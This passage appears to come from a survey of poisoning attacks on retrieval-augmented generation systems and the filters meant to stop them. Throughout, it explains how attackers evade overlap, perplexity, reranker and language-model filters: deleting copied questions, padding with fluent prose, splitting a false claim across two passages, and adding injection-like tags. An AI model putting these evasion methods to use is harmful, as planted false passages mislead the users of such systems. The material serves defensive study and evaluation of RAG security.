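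A passage aimed at a topic can still share many words with a question. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues targeted all questions that mention a given name. Their sample passages repeat that name several times and also contain an instruction to the model, which makes them prompt injections. With Contriever, the passages ranked in the top five for 46% of questions. Passages that GPT-4o wrote with many mentions of the name did so for only 6%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result. Verbatim containment would be close to zero for such passages, but frequency density might be high because it counts every repetition. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qian designed their searches to limit lexical overlap, and searching for similarity to the question may well reintroduce some of its words.

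### When the attacker has the wrong retriever

An attacker who can't reach the real retriever has to build the passages with a surrogate and hope that they carry over. Jung and colleagues used ANCE as the surrogate in every CamoDocs experiment, so even their main results with Contriever involve a transfer. Qian built passages with Contriever and tested them on five other retrievers:

| Real retriever | CamoDocs: ASR under the overlap filter (HotpotQA) | SilentRetrieval: in the top ten (Natural Questions) | SilentRetrieval: ASR |
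|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 75.2% | 84.6% (no transfer) | 57.5% |
| DPR | – | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | – | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 60.8% | – | – |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 48.2% | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | – | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | – | 57.2% | 34.6% |

Both attacks weaken but still work. Li and colleagues found that gibberish passages transfer poorly to a retriever the attacker hasn't seen. Readable text on the right subject probably transfers better because different encoders represent its meaning in largely similar ways, whereas gibberish exploits the quirks of one encoder. Keeping the choice of retriever private or changing the retriever gives a defender some protection, but not enough to rely on. The CamoDocs figures come only from HotpotQA, where omitting the question weakened the attack least.

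### Hybrid retrieval

A hybrid retriever makes shared words matter again. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a simple version that combines two scores:

- score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

The vector score v and the BM25 score b are both rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each question. Suppose α is 0.5, so the combined score is the average of the two. A clean passage with v = 0.8 and b = 0.7 scores 0.75. A camouflaged passage with v = 0.9 and b = 0.2 would rank above it on vector score alone, but its combined score is 0.55. If the attacker adds the question's words to raise b, the overlap filter has something to detect. The two defences complement each other, because hybrid retrieval on its own would raise the score of a passage that copies the question.

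Unlike the others, Thornton's attack plants two documents, and both must reach the top five. One is mostly harmless and prepares the context, and the other contains the malicious advice. Software edits both to move their embeddings where the attacker wants them. In a collection of 67,941 posts from the question-and-answer site Security Stack Exchange, 19 of 50 attacks (38%) got both documents into the top five with vector search. With hybrid retrieval, none did at any of three values of α. Inserting keywords into the documents didn't help in any of 25 configurations.

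Thornton then changed the attack to optimise vector similarity and shared words together, and its success rose to between 20% and 44%. This test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so weaker competition from other documents could explain part of the increase.

The result also depends on the collection. In 25 attacks on a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five for the target question every time, with or without hybrid retrieval. Thornton still counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for too many harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice.

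This attack is harder than the one-passage attacks described earlier because it requires two documents. With vector search on the security posts, at least one of the pair reached the top five in 72% of attacks, and both did in 38%. The fall from 38% to zero with hybrid retrieval is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a single false passage.

Qian's results are more relevant to that case and less encouraging. Switching from dense to hybrid retrieval reduced SilentRetrieval's top-ten rate from 84.6% to 79.2% and its ASR from 57.5% to 52.3%. The attack starts from a clean passage that already ranks first, which probably shares enough words with the question to rank reasonably well under BM25 too.

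### Reranking

A reranker scores the retrieved passages a second time, more carefully. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and one passage together instead of comparing two separate embeddings. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on a whole collection, so the system applies it to a shortlist.

Jung and colleagues used a cross-encoder to choose five of Contriever's top 100 passages. They don't report results for CamoDocs without a defence, but the overlap filter should remove few of its passages, so the results under that filter are a reasonable baseline. With Llama, reranking reduced the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 75.2% to 61.8%, but the rate rose from 40.4% to 47.3% on Natural Questions and from 27.7% to 35.0% on MS-MARCO. The pattern was the same with the other two open models.

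This is probably because passages without the question often miss the top five on these datasets but still make the 100-passage shortlist, and the reranker can then move them up. The reranker scores passages by their relevance to the question, and a passage with a false answer is highly relevant. Copying the question into the passage raises its score further, as the last row of the earlier table shows, so a system with a reranker especially needs an overlap filter.

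Reranking worked better against SilentRetrieval. Qian also built an adapted version of the attack by adding the reranker's score to the search objective. For the hybrid system, the objective included a term for shared words as well:

| System | Top ten | ASR | Top ten, adapted attack | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84.6% | 57.5% | – | – |
| Hybrid | 79.2% | 52.3% | – | – |
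| Dense + reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid + reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Adapting the attack to the reranker recovered just over half of the lost top-ten places. Adapting it to the combined system recovered about a quarter, because the search had to satisfy three retrieval scores and the fluency limit at once. Building one passage took 42 minutes for the reranker and 51 for the combined system, up from 15.

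The adapted attack used a reranker from the same family as the defender's, which favours the attacker. Two larger rerankers reduced the original attack's top-ten rate further, to about 68% or 69%, but Qian didn't adapt the attack to them. They also slowed each search more than the small reranker, which added 120 milliseconds, while the largest added 340.

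## Why can an overlap filter not be tightened to catch it?

Jung and colleagues' filter removes passages that score 0.8 or more, so CamoDocs passages only have to score below that. Lowering the threshold can remove the evidence the system needs before it removes the poisoned passages, because genuine passages that answer a question also share words with it, often more than camouflaged ones do.

### Three passages about a lighthouse

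Suppose a user asks "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" The place is invented, and so are its true designer, Ivo Lang, and the attacker's false one, Maren Holt. Counting whole words instead of characters makes the scores easy to check:

- O(q, x) = LCS(q, x) / (number of words in q)

LCS(q, x), the length of the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of question words that appear in the passage in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Ellery's" counts as "Ellery".

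| | Passage | Shared words, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (poisoned) | "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery? It was Maren Holt." | all seven | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| **B** (poisoned) | "Contemporary accounts credit Maren Holt with the plans for Port Ellery's harbour light." | the, Port, Ellery | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| **C** (honest) | "The lighthouse at Port Ellery was designed by Ivo Lang." | the, lighthouse, at, Port, Ellery | 5/7 = 0.71 |

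No threshold removes both poisoned passages, A and B, and keeps the honest one, C. A threshold of 0.8 removes only A. To remove B, the threshold has to fall to 3/7 or lower, and the filter then removes C as well. Changing the measure can make the problem worse. Word coverage ignores order, so it also counts "designed" in C and gives C a score of 6/7, or 0.86. A filter using that measure would remove C even at a threshold of 0.8.

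With the lower threshold, the model might be left with a passage about Port Ellery's fishing fleet, which shares two words with the question and doesn't mention the designer. The attacker can also get under the lower threshold by using fewer of the question's words. "Maren Holt drew up plans for Port Ellery's beacon" scores only 2/7. Kumar and Sahaym found in their specialist collections that avoiding so many words makes a passage harder to retrieve, so a tighter filter does hinder the attacker, but it hurts the defender more because it has already removed C.

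Edemacu and colleagues' threshold test showed the same problem on real data. FilterRAG's strictest setting eliminated far more correct answers than successful attacks. The poison in that test copied the question, so it was much easier to separate from legitimate text than B is.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the system retrieves five clean passages for each question, only one of which contains the answer, and the filter removes only that one. The filter's false-positive rate is 20%, but it has removed all the useful evidence.

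### The false part is rarely in the question

An overlap score depends on the question's words, and the question normally doesn't contain the answer. If the attacker takes C and replaces "Ivo Lang" with "Maren Holt", the new passage still scores 5/7. Swapping the names in any honest passage leaves its word-level score unchanged if neither name contains a word from the question. A character-level score may change slightly because some letters happen to match.

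FilterRAG includes a draft answer in its frequency density, but this doesn't help either. The small model would probably draft "Maren Holt" from the false version and "Ivo Lang" from the true one, so the counts would be about the same.

If an attacker makes poison by changing the answers in honest passages, the poisoned and honest passages have the same distribution of scores. Any threshold then removes the same share of both, so a filter that removes 90% of the poison also removes 90% of the honest passages it came from, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the attacker also rewords the poisoned passages to share less with the question, as in B, the AUROC falls below 0.5 because the honest passages now look more suspicious to the filter than the poisoned ones.

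Some questions do name a possible answer. For "Did Maren Holt design the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", a passage that credits Holt shares more words with the question than one that credits Lang. This doesn't help the filter, because the passage crediting Holt would have the same overlap if she had designed the lighthouse.

Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter on several signals, including word overlap, length, embeddings and comparisons between the retrieved passages, and tested it on passages made by this kind of swap. On their length-matched edits of real Natural Questions passages, the filter's AUROC was 0.518, close to chance, and it missed 94.8% of them at its normal threshold. In this filter, the other signals did not make up for the missing overlap signal.

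### Why low overlap is not a warning sign

B shares fewer words with the question than C does, but a filter that flagged unusually low scores to catch B would also flag true passages. For example, "Contemporary accounts credit Ivo Lang with the plans for Port Ellery's harbour light" is true and also scores 3/7. Filtering out passages like this would remove most of a dense retriever's advantage over BM25.

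A filter could combine both rules and keep only passages with a middling score. The attacker would then use C with the name changed, which scores 5/7. This helps the attacker, since more shared words tend to improve a passage's rank. The attacker can choose how much a poisoned passage overlaps with the query, while the defender has no control over the wording of honest passages.

Setting the threshold separately for each question doesn't solve the problem either. A filter that removes whichever retrieved passage overlaps most with the question would remove A if someone had planted it, but on the many questions that nobody has attacked, it would remove C or something like it.

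### Deleting only the copied question

The lighthouse passages are made up to illustrate the argument. Kumar and Sahaym tested the argument on a real attack by running several filters on PoisonedRAG's published passages for Natural Questions, first with the target question in front and then with only that question deleted. This is the test in which 93% of the passages were still retrieved after the deletion, so the attacker lost little by it.

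One of the filters was the simple containment filter described earlier. Another was RAGuard, from Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. RAGuard doesn't compare wording directly. It retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs, splits each one into two halves and calculates three quantities:

- Perplexity difference: PD(x) = f(first half) − f(second half)
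- Perplexity maximum: PM(x) = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)
- Text similarity: TS(x) = sim(E(q), E(x))

Here f is the logarithm of the perplexity of each half of a passage. If the halves have f = 3 and f = 5, then PD is −2 and PM is 5.

RAGuard removes a passage if its PD is among the lowest or highest 2.5% of values for a sample of the collection, or if its PM or TS is among the highest 2.5%. These cut-offs are meant to catch a false text joined to a retrieval string, which should read unevenly, read badly in one half or match the question too closely. Together, the four cut-offs could remove up to 10% of clean passages.

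Kumar and Sahaym's results for the two filters were:

| | Containment filter | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, question included | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Miss rate, question deleted | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| False-positive rate, question included | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False-positive rate, question deleted | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Miss rate, question deleted, threshold set for 5% false positives | 83.9% | 79.6% |

The containment filter fails because the text it checks for is no longer there. In the last row, letting the filter remove about twice as many clean passages, 5% instead of 2.3%, catches only about four more of every hundred poisoned ones. Its word-coverage term still catches a few because PoisonedRAG's texts were not written to avoid the question's words. It would probably do worse against a passage like B.

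RAGuard's decline is more surprising, because none of its tests depends on finding the question's words. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. That is still well above chance, but the scores overlap so much that the filter misses four out of five poisoned passages at a 5% false-positive rate. Text similarity probably explains part of the drop, since a passage that contains the question has an embedding close to the question's. Removing the question may also make the two halves read more alike.

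These results come from a small test. Kumar and Sahaym used 40 questions, one retriever and a small collection, and set the thresholds using the clean results for 20 other questions. They found no public code for RAGuard, so they wrote their own version. Mistakes in such versions can greatly affect the results. Kumar and Sahaym report that an earlier draft of their paper made another filter, DRS, look far worse than it was because they had calibrated it on too few documents.

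Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found three that had tried removing the copied question. In two of those, the filter became much less effective. All three reported the attack success rate at a single threshold, without a false-positive rate, so their results don't establish whether a different threshold would have helped.

### RAGuard in its authors' own tests

Cheng and colleagues report much better results for RAGuard. In their main test, it missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. They then tried two attacks meant to evade it, on those three datasets and two more they had made by rewriting texts with a language model. In one attack, GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned texts, and RAGuard missed 4.3% to 7.7% of them. In the other, people rewrote the texts to resemble clean ones, and it missed 0.8% to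 2.3%. False-positive rates in both tests stayed at or below 10%.

It's unclear whether these results show that rewording doesn't help the attacker, because Cheng and colleagues don't say if the rewritten passages still contained the question or another string added for retrieval. They do say that they focus on the white-box setting, where PoisonedRAG's passages open with a garbled string. RAGuard's perplexity tests are well suited to finding the join between that string and the readable text. If the string remained, rewriting the rest would do little to hide it and might make the contrast sharper. This would explain why the hand-written versions were easier to catch than the originals, which is otherwise hard to understand.

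Cheng and colleagues' description of RAGuard's similarity threshold also doesn't match their reported results. They say they derive the threshold from 1,000 random texts in the collection. Read literally, that rule would remove nearly everything the retriever returns, because the 15 best matches among 2.7 million passages will almost certainly be closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. The reported false-positive rates are far too low for that, so they presumably set the threshold in some other way. Kumar and Sahaym used clean passages that the retriever had returned for other questions, which is a more sensible comparison but may not be the same filter.

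The results for partial versions of RAGuard don't fit the published rule either. The full filter removes a passage if any test flags it, so with the same thresholds and passages it can't have a lower false-positive rate than a version that uses only some of the tests. Yet on Natural Questions, the version using only perplexity difference and text similarity has a false-positive rate of 40%, compared with 2.8% for the full filter. Either the thresholds or passages differed between versions, or some of the figures are wrong.

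Cheng and colleagues also give a formal guarantee. If ρ is the share of the collection that is poisoned, β is RAGuard's miss rate and k is the number of passages given to the model, then:

- accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − ρβ)²ρβ

With 500 poisoned texts among 2.7 million, a miss rate of 3.8% and k = 5, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is 0.0003%, which is too low to give useful protection. The proof also assumes that poisoned texts are no more common among the retrieved passages than in the whole collection, but the attack is designed to get them retrieved.

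RAGuard may still work well against the attacks that Cheng and colleagues ran. Their paraphrase tests don't show that it works when the question is removed from the passage, a case Kumar and Sahaym tested directly. Someone would need to run the original software on the shortened passages to settle the matter.

### Asking a language model to find the question

A more promising option is to replace the overlap score with a language model, which can recognise a question in any wording. Jung and colleagues' paraphrase detector, described earlier, held the three older attacks to an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.2% or less. In the same test, CamoDocs still succeeded on 72.9% of questions, only slightly less than against the character-matching filter. When they put the question back in front of the CamoDocs passages, the rate fell to 10.9%.

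The detector found the question in most cases where an attacker had included it, but CamoDocs passages don't include it in any form.

A broader instruction brings back the threshold problem, now applied to meaning. If the model flags every passage that answers the question, it will flag C along with A and B. Even the narrower instruction is slightly risky, because "The lighthouse at Port Ellery was designed by Ivo Lang" restates the question as a statement, which a strict judge might call a close paraphrase. The only difference that matters between C and its false twin is which name is correct, and the question contains no information about that.

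Such a detector is still useful when the user's wording differs from the attacker's. In most experiments the attacker copies the exact question the system will later receive, but in practice the attacker has to guess how people will phrase it. Suppose the user asks "Who was the architect of Port Ellery lighthouse?" Passage A shares four of the question's eight words in order and scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 misses it even though it contains the attacker's version of the question. The legitimate sentence "Ivo Lang was the architect of Port Ellery's lighthouse" scores 0.875, so the filter removes it. A language model would probably recognise the question in A.

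Different wording is also unlikely to stop the retriever from returning the poisoned passages. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of poisoned passages around one version of each question and then searched with five rewritten versions. Contriever returned both passages in at least 99.8% of cases on each of three datasets. Overlap filters may therefore do worse against passages with copied questions in real use than on benchmarks, where the user's wording is identical to the copy.

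### Splitting the claim between two passages

InceptionRAG also tests whether a filter can be evaded by dividing the false claim. One passage gives the target answer for a different but similar subject, and the other says that the two subjects share that answer. For the lighthouse, the pair might be:

- "Maren Holt designed the lighthouse at Cape Dorrow."
- "The lighthouses at Cape Dorrow and Port Ellery had the same designer."

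Neither sentence says that Holt designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery, but a model that reads both can work it out. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against FilterRAG on a system in which Gemini-2.0-Flash answered from ten passages, two of them planted. The table shows the ASR without a defence and then with FilterRAG:

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.3% → 3.4% | 88.0% → 40.6% |
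| HotpotQA | 76.2% → 11.6% | 90.3% → 15.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 51.3% → 37.0% | 83.3% → 57.0% |

FilterRAG stopped more than half of the InceptionRAG attacks on Natural Questions and most of them on HotpotQA, but fewer than a third on MS-MARCO. It also did poorly against PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, where the ASR was 37.0%, compared with 9% in Edemacu and colleagues' own test on that dataset with GPT-4. The two tests used different models and numbers of passages, so the gap doesn't prove that the threshold fails to carry over, but a defender would be unwise to assume that it will.

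Zhang and colleagues attribute InceptionRAG's success to splitting the false claim between two passages, so that neither has a high density of words that give it away. The draft answer may also contribute, because FilterRAG's small model reads one passage at a time and neither passage alone gives it the attacker's intended answer. For HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the extra chain of reasoning made the passages stand out among questions that already require several steps.

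The attack's strength comes partly from the split and partly from short tags. Zhang and colleagues add these tags to present the text as authoritative and to instruct the model how to connect the passages, and they use up to 25 queries per target to find tags that work. With no defense in place, removing the tags lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 88.0% to 42.0%. The tags resemble prompt injection, so a defender could look for them separately.

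InceptionRAG is not a low-overlap attack either, because each passage opens with the question, formatted as a subject line, and ends with a list of its keywords. A verbatim filter should remove both passages whenever the user's wording matches, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one among their five defences. Their result therefore shows a weakness in frequency density but provides little evidence about camouflaged passages. An attacker could leave out the subject line and keywords, though this would probably make the passages somewhat less likely to be retrieved. The two lighthouse sentences above each score 4/7, below the honest passage's 5/7, so a threshold low enough to remove them would also remove the honest passage.

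## Do fluency checks find these passages?

A fluency check measures how smoothly a passage reads, regardless of the question. It is good at catching text that a search procedure has scrambled, but bad at catching text written entirely by a language model. Camouflaged passages vary between these extremes. CamoDocs passages still contain a lot of scrambled text, so a stricter filter than the one in the published test would probably catch many of them. SilentRetrieval passages read almost as smoothly as clean ones.

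### Setting the threshold

A perplexity filter scores each retrieved passage with a small language model, often GPT-2. Perplexity, as defined earlier, depends only on m, the average surprise per token:

- m(x) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)
- PPL(x) = e^m(x)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. An average surprise of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, and an average of 5 gives about 148.

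The defender has no examples of future poison, so they have to set the filter's threshold using clean text. Kumar and Sahaym scored the clean passages that their retriever returned for 20 calibration questions and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which should remove about 1% of clean text. With at most 200 passages, that percentile is the second-highest score, so one or two odd documents determine how strict the filter is. On their test questions, the filter removed only about 0.3% of clean passages.

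Scrambled text goes over a threshold like this because almost every word in it is unlikely. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other language models tend to assign those tokens high probability too. Making the text false hardly changes the score. If a model gives the true year in an 80-token passage a probability of 10% and the false year 1%, the false year adds 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the total surprise but only 0.03 to the average per token, so the perplexity rises by about 3%. Perplexity varies much more than that among clean passages.

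Kumar and Sahaym's results for PoisonedRAG passages vary widely by collection:

| Collection | Miss rate at the 99th percentile | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, question included | 100% | 80.9% |
| Natural Questions, question deleted | 100% | 86.6% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 39.2% |
| Financial | 100% | 100% |

On Natural Questions the filter misses every poisoned passage, even though its AUROC is 0.773 with the copied question and 0.729 without it. Poisoned passages tend to score higher than clean ones, perhaps because they are short and a model has little context for predicting the first few words. But the most surprising clean passages score higher than all of the poisoned ones, and the threshold falls among those clean passages. Removing passages that are suspiciously easy to predict would not work either, because the poisoned passages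 are slightly harder to predict than average.

Deleting the question makes little difference here, as expected, since a fluency check doesn't compare passages with the question. The small drop in AUROC may come from the form of the questions. Many in this dataset are search queries without capitals or punctuation, which are probably harder for GPT-2 to predict than edited prose.

Perplexity detects the poisoned medical passages with an AUROC of 0.993, but these are a different kind of poison from the Natural Questions passages. Zou and colleagues generated the Natural Questions passages with a language model and published them. Kumar and Sahaym made the passages for the other three collections by filling in fixed sentence templates. They conclude that GPT-2 can detect their templates but not the original attack's prose.

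That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter missed all of the financial poison, which came from the same generator. The clean text probably accounts for the rest. The medical collection consists of uniform, well-edited research abstracts, so a clumsy template stands out. The financial collection draws on company reports full of tables and figures, which are hard to predict, so a threshold that keeps those passages will also keep a clumsy sentence. A defender therefore can't assume that a perplexity result from one collection will hold for another, even for the same attack.

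### How padding lowers the score

Because perplexity depends on an average, an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary text. If a passage has two parts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, and their average surprises are m₁ and m₂, then:

- m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose the threshold is an average surprise of 4, or a perplexity of 55. A suspicious sentence of 20 tokens has an average of 5, so the filter removes it. The attacker then adds 60 tokens of fluent text with an average of 3. The whole passage now averages (100 + 180)/80 = 3.5, a perplexity of 33, and the filter keeps it. The suspicious sentence is exactly as odd as before. (In practice the added text also changes how predictable the sentence is, but the averaging effect is usually larger.)

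Kumar and Sahaym tested this on the medical poison by padding it to the length of a clean document. They used three kinds of padding: real medical prose, the same prose with its words shuffled, and invented words. The table also includes their version of RAGuard, which compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves:

| Padding | Perplexity filter's miss rate | RAGuard's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
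| None | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Medical prose | 36.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled medical prose | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented words | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra length alone doesn't help the attacker. Adding shuffled or invented words raises the average surprise and makes the poison easier to catch, whereas adding fluent prose lowers the average.

The perplexity filter recovers well if the defender accepts losing more clean text. At a 5% false-positive rate, it misses only 9.2% of the poison padded with real prose, because the padding had pushed many passages just below a very cautious threshold. RAGuard still misses 69.4% at that rate, which is stricter than its usual false-positive rate of about 10%. It compares the two halves of a passage, which helps little when both are mostly real medical prose.

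### How fluent are SilentRetrieval passages?

SilentRetrieval builds a fluency check into the attack. Qian used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of clean Natural Questions passages and found a mean of 28.4, a standard deviation of 12.7 and a 95th percentile of 48.6. The attack requires a perplexity below 50 for both the edited passage and the finished version, which includes the false sentence. The finished passages average 32.4.

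The means differ by four points, or about a third of a standard deviation. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the AUROC would be about 0.59. Real perplexity scores are more skewed, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that no threshold would separate the two sets well. A GPT-2 filter would need a threshold below 50 to catch passages that all score below 50, and a threshold of 48.6 already removes 5% of clean text.

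Scoring passages with a model the attacker didn't use helps only a little. Qian rescored a sample of 500 documents with Llama-2-7B, and 91.3% of those the attack had accepted also passed a threshold based on that model, so a defender would catch only about nine in every hundred. The two models ranked the documents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Qian also describes PoisonedRAG as producing high-perplexity text that a simple filter could catch, and reports perplexity above 150 for the group of attacks that includes it. This seems to contradict Kumar and Sahaym's 100% miss rate. The likely explanation is that Kumar and Sahaym tested the readable black-box version, while Qian's description fits the white-box version, which has a garbled opening.

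### How fluent are CamoDocs passages?

CamoDocs passages read much worse, because the replacement words that best spread the embeddings apart tend to be rare ones that don't fit. Without the coherence step, the passages for HotpotQA have a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 738.6. Jung and colleagues reduced the mean to 401.3 by adding this step, which rules out the least natural replacements.

That is a 46% reduction, but the result is still about 14 times the mean that Qian found for clean Natural Questions passages. The two figures come from different collections, though both consist of Wikipedia text. Jung and colleagues also replaced words at random, without the coherence step, and measured a mean of 308.9, compared with 397.9 for the full method. So even after the coherence step, the deliberate replacements were harder to predict than random ones.

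The published samples fit these numbers. In a passage about a pop duo, the harmless half contains the phrase "catchy melodies and harm rains". One about film studios begins "In Transformers Wonderland Wonderland Expansion Transformers". The false half of each passage, which the attack leaves unchanged, reads like ordinary prose.

Even so, Jung and colleagues report that a perplexity filter hardly stops the attack. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded on 75.9% of questions despite the filter. They attribute this to the small number of changed tokens and to the coherence step. The high threshold is a simpler explanation. They set it at the highest perplexity of any clean passage the retriever had returned. This was a log-perplexity of 9.93, or a perplexity of about 20,500, which is roughly 50 times the average for CamoDocs. A clean passage with that score must be something like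 a string of symbols or a fragment of a table. At this threshold, the filter removes no clean passages and almost no poisoned ones.

The result therefore doesn't show that CamoDocs can evade a perplexity filter that a careful defender would use. A threshold near the 95th or 99th percentile of clean text might catch a large share of the passages. The exact share is hard to predict because a few extreme passages can raise the mean substantially, and Jung and colleagues don't give the distribution of scores. They could presumably also tighten the coherence step, but this would make the attack somewhat worse at its other aim. The step raised the attack success rate by only 0.4 percentage points in their tests, since the defence they were measuring didn't penalise odd prose.

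### Checking smaller pieces

A filter can avoid the effect of averaging by scoring each part of a passage separately and removing the passage if any part's perplexity is too high. CamoDocs should be vulnerable to this. For two halves of equal length, the perplexity of the whole is roughly the square root of the product of the halves' perplexities. If a passage scores 400 and its untouched half scores 30, the altered half must score about 400²/30, or 5,300. RAGuard compares halves to find this kind of contrast, but Jung and colleagues didn't include it among their defences.

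The filter would need to discard the whole passage. If it removed only the unreadable half, which disguises the false claim, the model would still receive that claim in readable prose.

Splitting a passage into pieces helps, but less than it first appears to, because smaller pieces have noisier scores and so need a higher threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier example, clean 80-token passages have a mean surprise of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If their scores follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is about 4. If the surprise of each token were independent of the others, 20-token pieces would have twice the standard deviation, 0.6. Each passage also has four pieces, and therefore four chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold for a piece has to rise to about 5. The suspicious sentence in the padded passage averaged exactly 5, so it would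 be a borderline case instead of a clear pass.

A related check measures how much perplexity varies within a passage, which is sometimes called burstiness. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang and colleagues tried this on passages from their own attack and from an older attack. It detected almost none of them and did worse than checking each passage's average perplexity, so they dropped it.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) takes a more selective approach. GMTP stands for gradient-based masked token probability, and the check has three steps:

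1. It uses the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to the passage's match with the question.
2. It hides those tokens.
3. It asks a masked language model, which is trained to fill in gaps, how likely the original tokens were. If they were very unlikely, the filter removes the passage.

In "Traffic first crossed the river at Varn in 1948", the important tokens might be "crossed" and "river", and a model could easily guess either from the rest of the sentence. In "span inaugurated pier quartz crossing toll", it could guess hardly any of the words. Padding shouldn't dilute this score much, because the check skips tokens that have little effect on retrieval.

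According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the evaluation of GMTP covered white-box PoisonedRAG, Adversarial Decoding and Phantom. The evaluation reports a false-positive rate, unlike most others in the survey. But all three attacks search for tokens that suit the retriever, and this search produces the unlikely words that GMTP detects.

Other passages should be harder for GMTP to detect. Black-box PoisonedRAG text has no optimised tokens. CamoDocs text has many unlikely words, but the attack chooses them to spread the embeddings apart, not to match the question, so GMTP might not select them. GMTP is more likely to detect SilentRetrieval passages. SilentRetrieval's search chooses words for their effect on retrieval and limits only the passage's average perplexity, so a few words could still be very unlikely in context. These are predictions from how the methods work, and an experiment could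 easily overturn them.

### Asking a language model whether text is natural

A passage can have low perplexity and still be nonsense. Repetitive or rambling text is easy to predict one token at a time, even if it doesn't say anything. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with BEAST, an earlier attack that assembles text from tokens a language model considers likely. They compared two filters:

- A perplexity filter using Qwen3-8B, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of real documents.
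- A readability filter in which GPT-4o gives each passage a score from 0 to 5, and the system rejects anything below 2.

They ran the filters on passages from BEAST and from their own attack, Adversarial Decoding. For the passages aimed at RAG systems, the filters caught these shares:

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 13.3% | 0.0% |

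They also tested text written to make a model ignore its safety training or to get past a safety classifier. The perplexity filter caught none of these texts from either attack, while the readability filter caught 45% and 60% of BEAST's.

Adversarial Decoding gets past it by adding readability to the search. A whole-number grade from 0 to 5 is a poor guide for a search, because most small changes to a text leave the grade the same. The attack's own readability score is finer, because it uses the raw scores, z, that a model gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

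- r = (z_yes − z_no) / (z_yes + z_no)

If the raw scores are 10.2 and 9.8, r is 0.4/20, or 0.02. If a different next word changes them to 10.4 and 9.6, r rises to 0.04, so r reflects the improvement even though the answer is "yes" both times. The search treats all values of r above 0.05 as equal, so making an already readable text more readable doesn't raise its rank.

The attack used Llama-3.1-8B as its judge, while the filter used GPT-4o, so an attacker doesn't need access to the defender's model or even one of similar quality. A defender gains little by keeping the judge secret if different judges agree about what is readable. Zhang and colleagues found that their score agreed with both GPT-4o and human readers.

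They conclude that fluency and readability can't automatically distinguish their documents from natural ones. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they ran both filters at only one threshold, and a cut-off of 2 out of 5 is lenient. A passage that scores 2 gets through even if most real documents score 4 or 5. But raising the cut-off would remove more real documents, and about 3% of those in MS-MARCO already score below 2. Even at the current cut-off, if the failures are independent, a system that retrieves five clean passages would lose at least one of them on about 14% of questions.

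Jung and colleagues also tested a language model as a filter, but asked it something different. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model designed for safety classification, the question and one passage at a time, and it decided whether the passage was legitimate evidence. The loose perplexity filter makes a convenient baseline, since it removes so little. With Llama on HotpotQA, the attack success rates were:

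| Attack | Loose perplexity filter | Language-model filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 63.7% | 31.4% |
| CorruptRAG | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| CamoDocs | 75.9% | 71.2% |

The filter halved the success of prompt injection, which contains an obvious command. It had little effect on the two attacks that state a false answer in ordinary sentences. Results for CamoDocs were similar with the other models, including GPT-5.4-mini (70.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (67.7%).

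The filter's instruction probably explains why it let through so many passages with prose as odd as the CamoDocs samples. A passage that is on topic and clearly supports an answer looks like evidence, even if half of it is badly written. A model asked only about readability might reject many of the same passages, but it would still miss black-box PoisonedRAG passages, which read normally.

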